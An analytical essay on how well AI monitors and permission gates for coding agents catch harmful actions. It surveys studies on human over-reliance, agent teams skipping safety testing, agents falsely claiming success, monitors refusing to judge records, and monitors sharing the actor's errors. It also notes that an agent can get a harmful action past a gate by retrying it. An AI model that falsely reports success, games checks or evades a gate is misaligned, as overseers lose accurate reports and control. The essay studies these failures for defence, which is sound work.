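Users who let a gate approve actions usually still read the finished code and take over when the prompts return. They may do both less well if they assume that anything the gate allowed is fine.

Aviation researchers tested a close parallel in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid was right on 88 events, silent on 6 and wrong on 6. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the instruments never did.

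When the aid was silent, students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it 3.92 times out of 6. Students with the aid still did better overall than those without it. The table gives average correct responses, with the middle row found by subtraction.

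| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 when it failed. At those rates, it would stop helping once it failed on about 20% of events, compared with 12% in the experiment. The true threshold might be higher, because people would probably rely less on a worse aid. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) lists several explanations from the research for why people rely on such aids, including a tendency to save effort and to feel less responsible for a task shared with a computer.

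Students using a simple simulator may be easier to mislead than experts, but expertise only partly protects against this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

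Programmers make a similar mistake with automated tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the automated checks. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions. They resolved only 28 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. When the checks failed visibly, participants readily noticed the fault. The study had no group without checks, so it can't show that passing checks made people less careful.

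The form of the monitor's output may matter as much as its accuracy. In fact-checking experiments described in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), some forms of AI assistance helped raters most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, with no overall gain. Raters who saw the evidence the AI had gathered, but not its judgement, did better than unassisted raters when that judgement was correct (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was incorrect. A monitor could likewise show the user which branches a command will delete before giving its verdict.

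People may also lose the skill of checking if they stop practising it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a colonoscopy study that found a decline in unaided detection, but notes that reduced effort or a different mix of cases could also cause such a decline. To separate the causes, it proposes giving a checking tool to teams in random order and testing their unaided detection over time. Without such a result for coding agents, nobody knows how well auto mode's users will review prompts in two years, when a session is blocked and they have to handle the prompts themselves again.

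### How agents behave when others share the work

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both on the given data. The team's manager split the task into eight modules, one for each of its eight coders.

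The teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points less of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two less capable models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents that would have tested and repaired the whole program if working alone did neither when assigned one module. The researchers had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Across five models, the single agent's advantage over the team averaged 24 points, but it fell to 4 after a statistical adjustment for those three behaviours. The agents may have been following instructions, since their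 training teaches them not to stray far beyond an assigned task.

Extra reviewers did not reliably close the gap, whether each coder had a dedicated reviewer, the coders reviewed one another, or a manager reviewed everything. Telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably close it either. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one coder who was responsible for the safety of the complete program and could change any file. With this remedy, the share of cases caught was 32 percentage points higher than with the ordinary team.

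The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the gap. Nobody randomly assigned agents to run or skip the tests, so the adjustment doesn't prove that skipping them caused the harm. In a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the gap was only 3 to 17 points. The same three behaviours accounted for about 16% of that gap, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. All the models came from Anthropic.

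The experiment also differs from auto mode because dividing the work had already made the agents less careful before any reviewer was added. No condition tested a lone agent with a reviewer. The results give a reason to doubt that more review restores lost care, but they don't show that a gate makes a lone agent careless. An agent in Claude Code usually still has the whole task, so the effect should be smaller there. A direct test would run the same agent with and without telling it that a gate is checking it, and count the harmful actions it attempts before the gate intervenes.

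### Growth in the number of actions

A gate can lower the risk of each action and still leave more harm in total, if users respond by giving the agent more to do. Let H₀ be the number of harmful actions that the agent attempts under the baseline and H₁ the number it attempts with the gate. With the average loss unchanged, total harm rises when H₁·m₁ is greater than H₀·m₀, or

H₁ / H₀ > m₀ / m₁

Harm therefore rises if the number of harmful attempts grows by a factor greater than the old pass-through rate divided by the new one. In the tester study, 910 dangerous commands got past the humans and 116 got past the classifier, so attempts would have to grow more than about eightfold for harm to rise. Against other baselines, much less growth would be enough.

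| Baseline | Harmful actions that run at baseline | Harmful actions that run with the gate | Break-even growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check (Anthropic's overeager actions) | 100% | 17% | 5.9 times |
| Habitual approver (the 1,053 testers) | 86% | 11% | 7.8 times |
| Older classifier (Apollo's attacks) | 12% | 7% | 1.7 times |
| Careful reviewer (invented 5% miss rate) | 5% | 17% | 0.3 times |

For the careful reviewer, total harm rises unless the agent attempts about 70% fewer harmful actions than before. All four thresholds also fall if users start handing over more dangerous work. If the average loss doubles, the habitual approver's threshold drops from about 8 to about 4.

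There are reasons to expect some growth. Economists use the term moral hazard when protection from the consequences encourages someone to take more risk. Safety engineers use risk compensation for the long-debated idea that drivers with seatbelts or better brakes drive less cautiously. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) applies both ideas to systems that automatically undo an agent's mistakes, where the developer gains speed and somebody else suffers from the failures. A gate that reduces the user's worry creates a similar incentive.

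It is unclear how much growth has occurred. Vorwerck reports that Claude works "9x longer between interruptions" than it did under the previous default. This figure measures time between interruptions and doesn't count actions, so although nine is more than eight, it doesn't show that auto mode has raised total harm. If a 90-minute job used to stop for approval every ten minutes, removing the prompts may let the agent work nine times as long without a break while running exactly the same commands. OpenAI's statement that Codex sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often has the same limitation.

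Output gives a better clue to how much harmful attempts would grow. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, users of the mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). If harmful attempts grew in proportion, they would increase by a factor of 1.25, far below the threshold for habitual approvers. But they could grow more than pull requests do, because an agent may take many actions that never lead to a pull request.

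Individual users can come much closer to the threshold. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck about running three or four sessions at once and about an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. A user who goes from one supervised session to four unsupervised ones, each with twice as many actions, multiplies the number of agent actions by eight.

More total harm doesn't by itself make the gate a mistake, because the extra actions also do useful work. The monitor's rule leaves out the value of that work because it assumes the agent does the same work with or without a monitor. If the gate is the reason for the extra work, that work also has to pass the actor's test, counting only the harm the gate lets through. In the earlier worked example, each harmless action had to be worth about 1 unit to cover the agent's harm without a gate. With a gate that lets through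 11% of harmful actions, about 0.11 units is enough, before counting any losses the gate itself causes. An overnight run could easily meet that threshold and still do more damage than the user's earlier, closely watched sessions did.

### Users who would otherwise have no check

One can object that strict standards protect nobody if users respond by turning off every safeguard. If a company withholds a monitor until it performs as well as a careful reviewer, people who find the permission prompts intolerable will run the agent unchecked rather than review its actions carefully.

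A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start with the permission prompts off. In mid-2026 the share of users with hand-written allow rules for shell commands was also growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Users had accepted the risk because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. These reports can't show how often damage occurs, but they confirm that having no check is a realistic baseline and that it contributes to losses.

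How widely the objection applies depends on who switches to the gate. Suppose 100 harmful actions are spread evenly across sessions, and a quarter of the sessions have no check. To make the case as hard as possible for the gate, suppose the rest all have a reviewer who misses only 5% of harmful actions.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions in unchecked sessions | Harmful actions in reviewed sessions | Total |
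|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 25 | 4 | 29 |
| Gate in every session | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Gate only where there was no check | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Putting the gate everywhere reduces the total number of harmful actions from 29 to 17, even though most users get a worse check than they had. But those 17 could do more damage than the 29, because people tend to review most carefully where mistakes would be most serious. Total damage rises if a harmful action in a reviewed session does more than about 2.3 times as much damage as one in an unchecked session.

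Using the gate only where there was no check works best by a wide margin. A company can come close to this by offering the gate as an option. A default makes this harder because it mainly affects people who never changed their settings. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default in August, users who had already chosen another mode got at most a one-time prompt asking whether to switch. Those who had left manual approval on moved to auto mode in new sessions without having to choose it, so the gate replaced their own checks, whether those were good or bad.

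## Whether a capable agent is also a capable monitor

A company may infer that a model that does a task well can also judge whether the task was done well. If that inference were reliable, good results as an actor would predict a low miss rate as a monitor, and the company could skip much of the separate testing.

Two arguments support the inference that a capable agent is also a capable monitor. First, judging an action often takes the same knowledge as performing it. Recognising that a command deletes remote branches, for example, requires knowledge of how the command works, and a model that writes such commands has that knowledge. Second, judging can be easier than doing. Checking a completed Sudoku takes a minute, while solving it may take an hour, so a model that can do the harder job should be able to do the easier one.

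A monitor has to answer questions that the actor's task never raises. A command can be written correctly and still delete the wrong branches. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in auto mode came from misreading the user's consent, and knowing more about commands would not have prevented them.

### Solving problems and checking answers

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including maths, logic puzzles and science questions. Each model solved the problems, then reasoned about its own and other models' answers and marked each one correct or incorrect. Models that solved more problems also tended to mark answers more accurately, which is good evidence that a capable agent is also a capable monitor.

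Accuracy at marking is a poor guide to what a checker adds, though. Let p be the share of problems the solver gets right, f the share of correct answers the checker rejects (its false-alarm rate) and m the share of wrong answers it accepts (its miss rate). If the solver keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, the share of accepted answers that are correct approaches

p·(1 − f) / [p·(1 − f) + (1 − p)·m]

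Lu and colleagues subtract p from this to get the "verifier gain", which measures the increase in right answers compared with no check and does not account for cost. The table uses invented numbers to show how the gain and the accuracy can move in opposite directions.

| | Weaker model checks itself | Stronger model checks itself |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 60% | 90% |
| Correct answers rejected | 10% | 5% |
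| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 70% |
| Accuracy at marking | 82% | 88.5% |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 82% | 92% |
| Gain | 22 points | 2 points |

The stronger model grades more accurately mainly because it approves nearly everything, and nearly everything it grades is correct. It catches less than a third of its own mistakes.

The real results followed a milder version of this pattern. Better solvers accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, such as a smaller Qwen3 model. Self-checking gave the smallest gains, and those gains did not grow with solving skill. Checking answers from a different family gave the largest gains, and better solvers accepted slightly fewer of the wrong ones. Extra training in reasoning improved the Qwen3 models' solving accuracy by 35.4% on average and made them better at checking other families' answers,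 but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

One reason may be that strong reasoning models already check their work as they go. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. So when a Qwen3 solution still contains a mistake, the model has usually missed it in one check already.

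Gains also depended on the task, and were larger in maths and logic than on questions of fact, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. That weakens the first argument for the inference, because if judging takes the same knowledge as doing, a monitor that knows no more than the actor will probably lack the knowledge the actor was missing.

### Stronger actors make mistakes that are harder to catch

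Even when a monitor checks other models' work, its recall depends on which model produced it. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models answered maths, knowledge and reasoning questions and then judged one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern was similar for nearly every checker in all three subjects.

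The weak models' wrong answers often contained surface errors, such as self-contradictions. A strong model that overlooked a case early tended to reason consistently from there, so its solution looked sound.

Suppose a company replaces a weak actor that makes 40 mistakes in 100 tasks with a strong one that makes 10 (both error rates are invented). With the recall figures above, the monitor would stop 27 of the weak actor's mistakes and miss 13, but it would stop only about 2 of the strong actor's and miss 8. The upgrade still helps, but undetected mistakes fall by only about a third, while the actor's mistakes fall by three quarters. A better actor can therefore lower a monitor's recall as well as its precision, and testing the monitor on the old actor would not reveal either change.

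A stronger monitor doesn't necessarily solve this. Across all problems, models that were better at answering were clearly better at judging on average, but the relationship was strongest on problems of medium difficulty and nearly vanished on hard ones. On hard maths problems, judging accuracy levelled off at about 65%, averaged equally over right and wrong answers, compared with 50% for guessing. When the answers came from strong models, GPT-4o as the judge improved the results little more than the small Qwen2.5-7B did.

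Skill at the task did help prevent some false alarms. The checkers often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were checking. On hard problems, 39.1% of the correct answers they wrongly rejected involved a mistake in the checker's own solution. A monitor that can't do the actor's job may therefore block good work because its own answer is wrong.

These results come from models much weaker than today's coding agents and concern mistakes in exam-style questions. A mass deletion on a shared server may be easy to spot no matter how capable the agent is. The results apply more directly to harm that looks like competent work, such as a subtle security flaw in a long program.

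### How widely monitors differ

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how well 22 general models detect misbehaviour. It paired each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless response to the same request. The examples covered open breaches of safety or permission rules, answers swayed by hints in the question, and specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording or the test of a task while defeating its purpose.

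Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and false-alarm rates varied about as much. Models with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. Some of the spread therefore reflects how readily a model flags anything, which a developer may be able to adjust with different instructions. Much of the spread has other causes, since the correlation accounts for only about 29% of the variation and many models were worse than some other model on both errors. A large model could also perform poorly. Llama-3.1-70B had one of the highest false-alarm rates, as did its 8B counterpart.

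Training a small model as a monitor made it better at catching only the kind of misbehaviour in its training data. After Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on insecure code, its miss rate on new examples of insecure code fell from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%. But its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%. The skill didn't transfer even though both tasks involve judging code, so a company can't treat a model's skill at catching one kind of harm as evidence that it can catch another.

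Comparisons of commercial safety filters also give little reason to rank monitors by general ability. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems that detect harmful requests and responses, some of them general models and others classifiers trained only for detection. Within a model family, capability did not predict how much a system caught, though newer or larger models raised fewer false alarms. The best specialised classifiers matched the best general models at spotting openly harmful content, with detection rates of 93–96%. The specialised classifiers also typically ran about five times faster. General models did better on most tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules.

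### False claims of success

An airline's agent may tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and examines it in 9,876 records of simulated customer service. The agents, from eight model families, completed 82% of their tasks. In 616 of the 1,730 failures, the agent ended by claiming that the job was done.

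Five language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the agents, then judged whether the agent in a record had finished its task. Advani scored each judge by the probability that it would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score, 0.64, when the agent's closing message was removed. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, which the agent never had.

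A simple classifier that weighs words and pairs of words scored about 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. It couldn't issue a refund or hold a conversation, so a monitor can also be useful without being a capable actor.

The judges seem to have treated confident language as evidence of success. They consistently rated runs in which the agent falsely claimed success as more complete than runs in which it admitted failure. The classifier had learned from labelled examples that some confident language often accompanies failure.

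The study's comparison at a 10% flagging limit overstates the gap between the classifier and the best judge. Under that limit, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the judge caught 13%. But the published recall and precision imply that false successes made up about 7% of the records in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge could catch only about 22% of them under the limit. The scores of 0.83 and 0.64 are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on the share of false successes. In a second test, on agents that used personal apps, the classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54. That test contained no successful runs, so a judge that correctly called every run a failure could have scored close to 0.5.

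The classifier did worse in settings it was not trained on, scoring at most about 0.7 when trained on airline records and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, its score recovered to around 0.8. The judges had no such examples and were older models than companies would use now. Neither method included checking the database, which would have shown whether the refund existed.

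### When a monitor refuses to look

Companies train models to decline dangerous requests. When an actor refuses to design a toxin, the refusal prevents the harm. But if a monitor refuses to examine a record that may contain a toxin design, the record goes unchecked. The same training can therefore improve a model's results as an actor while making it less useful as a monitor.

Refusal is also a problem for an actor when the request is legitimate. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that models declined 6.4% of requests to translate criminal-court material and 7.2% of requests to summarise it. A court would still need those documents. The problem is worse for a monitor, because its job is to read harmful material. Two of the models in Hall and Thompson's study, for instance, refused to audit the logs at all under METR's original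 instructions.

In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) measured how refusal depends on the material. They gave models 200 protein sequences to screen: 100 known toxins, standing in for more dangerous agents, and 100 harmless proteins. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a verdict on 29 of the toxins and 82 of the harmless proteins. Sonnet 5 gave one on 43 toxins and 63 harmless proteins. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a verdict on all 200.

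The researchers then ran the three Claude models on a larger set of 482 toxins and 362 harmless proteins. Opus 4.8 declined to judge 368 of the toxins and 24 of the harmless proteins, and Sonnet 5 declined to judge 399 toxins and 136 harmless proteins. The error rates of these two models depend almost entirely on what happens after a refusal. Ali and colleagues report the first two rows of the table, and the third follows from their counts.

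| Treatment of refusals | Opus 4.8 recall | Opus 4.8 false alarms | Sonnet 5 recall | Sonnet 5 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the count | 28.1% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Counted as alarms | 83.0% | 8.0% | 83.2% | 37.6% |
| Counted as approvals | 6.6% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

A gate that blocks the action whenever the model refuses would get the results in the second row, and a gate that lets the action run would get those in the third. The software around the model determines which applies, so testing the model alone can't measure the gate's recall. Opus 4.8's refusals are informative because it declined toxins over eleven times as often as harmless proteins, and an operator could reasonably send every refusal to a person. Sonnet 5's refusals are less useful because it also declined more than a third of the harmless proteins.

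Leaving refusals out also distorts estimates of how common a harm is. Half of the first 200 proteins were toxins, but toxins made up only 26% of those that Opus 4.8 judged. An analyst who looked only at the verdicts would underestimate the share of toxins even if every verdict were right.

A model that is willing to judge every case can still be a poor monitor. Haiku 4.5 gave a verdict on every protein in the larger set and allowed all 482 toxins, often describing them as harmless antimicrobial proteins. A trained protein classifier caught 98.8% of the toxins with a false-alarm rate of 8%, the same rate as Opus 4.8 when its refusals are counted as alarms.

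Protein screening is very different from a coding monitor's work, so these counts don't show that Sonnet 5, the default model behind auto mode's classifier, refuses to judge shell commands. But they do show that refusals can be frequent and concentrated on the harmful cases, so a monitor's results should include them. Refusals are easy to leave out by accident. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that, during testing of a Brazilian Portuguese model, the Claude judge refused to score two of six safety questions, whatever the answer said. The reported average had covered only the other four, with no indication that two were missing.

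### The abilities each role needs

An actor has to complete tasks, stay within what the user authorised and report when it can't finish. Being able to complete tasks doesn't guarantee the other two. In Advani's customer-service records, the share of failures that ended in a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model tended to conclude that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

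A monitor needs some knowledge of the task, along with four abilities that an actor's results may not reveal.

A monitor must attend to long records, because the harmful step may be one among thousands, or the harm may lie in several steps that each look innocent. In AutoMonitor-Bench, models acting as monitors often failed to flag answers that a hint had influenced. Asking them to quote evidence helped little, probably because no single passage contained the problem. For overt safety violations, the same request reduced misses but sharply increased false alarms.

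An actor must choose one command, but a monitor is more useful if it scores how suspicious each record is instead of answering only yes or no, because the operator can then choose how many alarms to accept. When Advani's classifier flagged the top 5% of records, it caught 51% of false successes with 72% precision. When it flagged the top 20%, it caught 89% with 31% precision.

A monitor has to read and judge content that the same model should refuse to produce as an actor. Its operator needs to know the rate at which it refuses to judge records, measured separately for harmful and harmless ones.

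Two runs of an actor can produce different programs that both work, but if a gate gives different verdicts on the same action, an agent can get a harmful action through by trying again. Suppose a gate misses 17% of harmful actions and its errors are independent across attempts. An agent that tries the same harmful action up to three times, auto mode's limit on consecutive blocks, has a 43% chance of getting it through. If the gate always gives the same verdict on the same action, the chance stays at 17%.

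Ali and colleagues found that identical queries sometimes produced different verdicts, even when the randomness setting was fixed. DeepSeek-v4-flash caught none of the toxins in an earlier run and 78% of those it judged in a later one, though the model version had changed in between. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that gives a judge the same item in two phrasings, measures consistency only where the judge returned a verdict on both. It reports refusals separately, since otherwise a judge that refused everything would get a perfect score.

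## Monitors that make the same mistakes as the actor

When Sonnet 5 proposes a command in Claude Code and a second copy of Sonnet 5 approves it, both copies may have misread the user's request in the same way. The second copy could catch most other agents' mistakes and still approve many of this agent's. What matters is how often the monitor misses the mistakes that this actor makes:

P(harm passes) = P(actor errs) × P(monitor misses, given that the actor erred)

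Suppose an actor makes a harmful mistake in 2% of cases, and a monitor misses 10% of the harmful actions in a general test set. The 10% was measured on other mistakes, which people or other models may have made, so the monitor's miss rate on this actor's mistakes could be different. If it is also 10%, harm gets through in 0.2% of cases. If it is 50%, harm gets through in 1% of cases, five times as often.

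A company can measure how often the actor makes mistakes by testing the actor alone. To measure how often the monitor misses those mistakes, it has to test the monitor on mistakes by the particular actor it will watch. If the actor makes mistakes in 2% of cases, collecting 100 mistakes takes about 5,000 cases, and someone has to identify them without relying on the monitor.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes comparing the two kinds of test by dividing the monitor's miss rate on the actor's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes planted independently of the actor. A ratio of 1 means the monitor and actor fail independently. In the example, the ratio is 5. The ratio is specific to each monitor-actor pair, because the same monitor may share many errors with one actor and few with another.

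Anthropic's published results for auto mode don't include this ratio. The classifier missed a larger share of real overeager actions than of synthetic examples of data leaks, but the difference in the kind of harm could explain the gap.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison, which kept the same questions and changed only the model writing the wrong answers, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges' scores fell by 17.8 percentage points on average, even though an automated check had rated the two sets of errors as equally subtle. The judges' order from best to worst mostly stayed the same. A general test can therefore help a company choose between monitors, but it can't supply the miss rate for the formula.

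### Why errors coincide

Two models can fail on the same tasks simply because some tasks are harder than others. The table uses invented rates and assumes that the models make mistakes independently within each kind of task.

| Tasks | Share of tasks | Actor errs | Monitor would miss an error | Harm passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Hard | 10% | 11% | 55% | 6.05% |
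| All | 100% | 2% | 10% | 0.65% |

The averages are the same 2% and 10% as before, yet harm passes in 0.65% of cases instead of 0.2%. More than half of the actor's errors fall on the hard tasks, where the monitor is weakest, so it misses about a third of them. In general,

P(harm passes) = P(actor errs) × average miss rate across tasks + covariance

The covariance is positive when the monitor tends to be weak on the same tasks as the actor. Ghanem takes this result from Eckhardt and Lee, who used it to explain why programs written by separate teams fail on the same inputs.

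In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-launch program and confirmed that the programs failed on the same inputs more often than independent errors would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected from independent errors. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

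Shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion but don't necessarily eliminate it. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among three programs, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131.

Models with the same training may also share blind spots unrelated to difficulty. Ghanem argues that the flaws a model tends to write look normal to it, so another copy is less likely to flag them.

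### Self-attribution bias

A model may also judge an action more leniently when it appears to be the model's own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested this with ten models on four coding and tool-use datasets. The first used real software issues, with test suites that showed whether a model's patch worked. The second added code comments that steered models into writing insecure patches. The third contained 200 computer-use scenarios, such as phishing emails. In the fourth, an AI assistant with access to company email could leak confidential documents.

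The researchers compared how the model rated the same action at different positions in the conversation. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a fresh context. In the "previous turn" format, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produced an action and rated it in a single reply.

For the software patches, Khullar and colleagues report AUROC, which here is the chance that a monitor rates a random working patch above a random faulty one. Advani used the same measure for judges of false success.

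| How the monitor saw its own patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 |
| Same turn | 0.89 |

One of the ten monitors ranked the faulty patch first in about 1% of pairs in a fresh context, but in 8% to 11% when the patch appeared as its own work. The ratings rose mainly for faulty patches, so a developer couldn't fully correct the problem by raising the score required for approval.

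The effect on approvals could be large. In one setting, monitors were five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch that had followed a planted instruction. In the email scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Extreme shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

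Telling a monitor who wrote a patch had little effect on its rating. Khullar and colleagues showed monitors insecure patches in a fresh context and attributed them to the monitor, attributed them to another model, or named no author. Each monitor's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of ten across these conditions. Large shifts appeared when the patch was in the model's own turn and the model had actually written it. Khullar and colleagues suggest that the earlier output acts as a commitment that biases the later judgement, and that a label in a fresh context doesn't recreate this commitment, but they didn't establish the mechanism.

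Hiding the author's name is a weak safeguard against judges favouring their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that judges ranked their own answers more favourably than outside judges did, and that hiding or revealing names changed this preference by only about 8%. Labels may matter more in other settings, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that they bias judges.

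The bias is also easy to overlook in testing. A developer will often collect one fixed set of actions and show it to every candidate monitor. If another model wrote those actions, most of the bias disappears, even when the prompt presents them as the monitor's own. In the patch test, AUROC was 0.99 for such examples in both self-attributing formats. A developer who relied on that score would expect near-perfect discrimination and get 0.89 or 0.92 once the monitor judged its own patches. An alarm threshold chosen on the fixed examples would also be wrong. (Fixed examples didn't hide the bias everywhere. In the computer-use scenarios, ratings shifted even though the monitor hadn't produced the actions.)

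Khullar and colleagues used short, simple prompts and models no newer than GPT-5, so we don't know how large the effect is in long sessions with current agents. Auto mode should avoid much of the bias because its classifier judges each action in a separate call and never receives the agent's prose.

### How similar are models' mistakes?

Two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes have nothing in common. If each is right 90% of the time, independent models will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce:

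similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree on 65% of questions, with both right on 64% and both choosing the same wrong option on 1%. If they actually agree on 79%, they exceed that baseline by 14 percentage points out of a possible 35, so their similarity is 0.14 / 0.35, or 0.4. A similarity of 0 means they agree no more than independent models, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects cases where the models nearly chose the same option.

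Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and this held after adjusting for the answering model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

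They then compared 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. They grouped the models by accuracy and measured each one's similarity to models from other developers in its group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. If the trend continues, better actors and better monitors will each make fewer errors, but a larger share of the actor's remaining errors may get past the monitor. The results are correlations, though, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from an agent's work.

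More recent models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For n judges with average error correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

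n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

For these three, that comes to about 1.4. Five much weaker open models had an error correlation of only 0.20 on the same questions.

### What bounds and probes reveal

A correlation that looks small can greatly increase the chance of a joint error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same fixed claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Then

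P(both accept a false claim) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

The probability that the actor and monitor both err can't exceed the smaller of their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and can't fall below p₁ + p₂ − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. If an actor errs in 2% of cases and a monitor would err in 10% of them, harm could pass in anywhere from 0% to 2% of cases. If their errors were independent, it would pass in 0.2%. A correlation of 0.19 between their errors raises this to 1%, so the monitor misses half of the actor's errors.

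Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether reading a model's internal state would help. On 15 open models, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They then compared the probes with the models' own yes-or-no answers, adjusting for how often each accepted claims. The table gives shares of all false claims.

| | Models' answers | Probes |
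|---|---|---|
| Both accept the claim | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The probes' errors were about as correlated as the answers' errors (0.28 and 0.25, respectively). The comparison also favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples.

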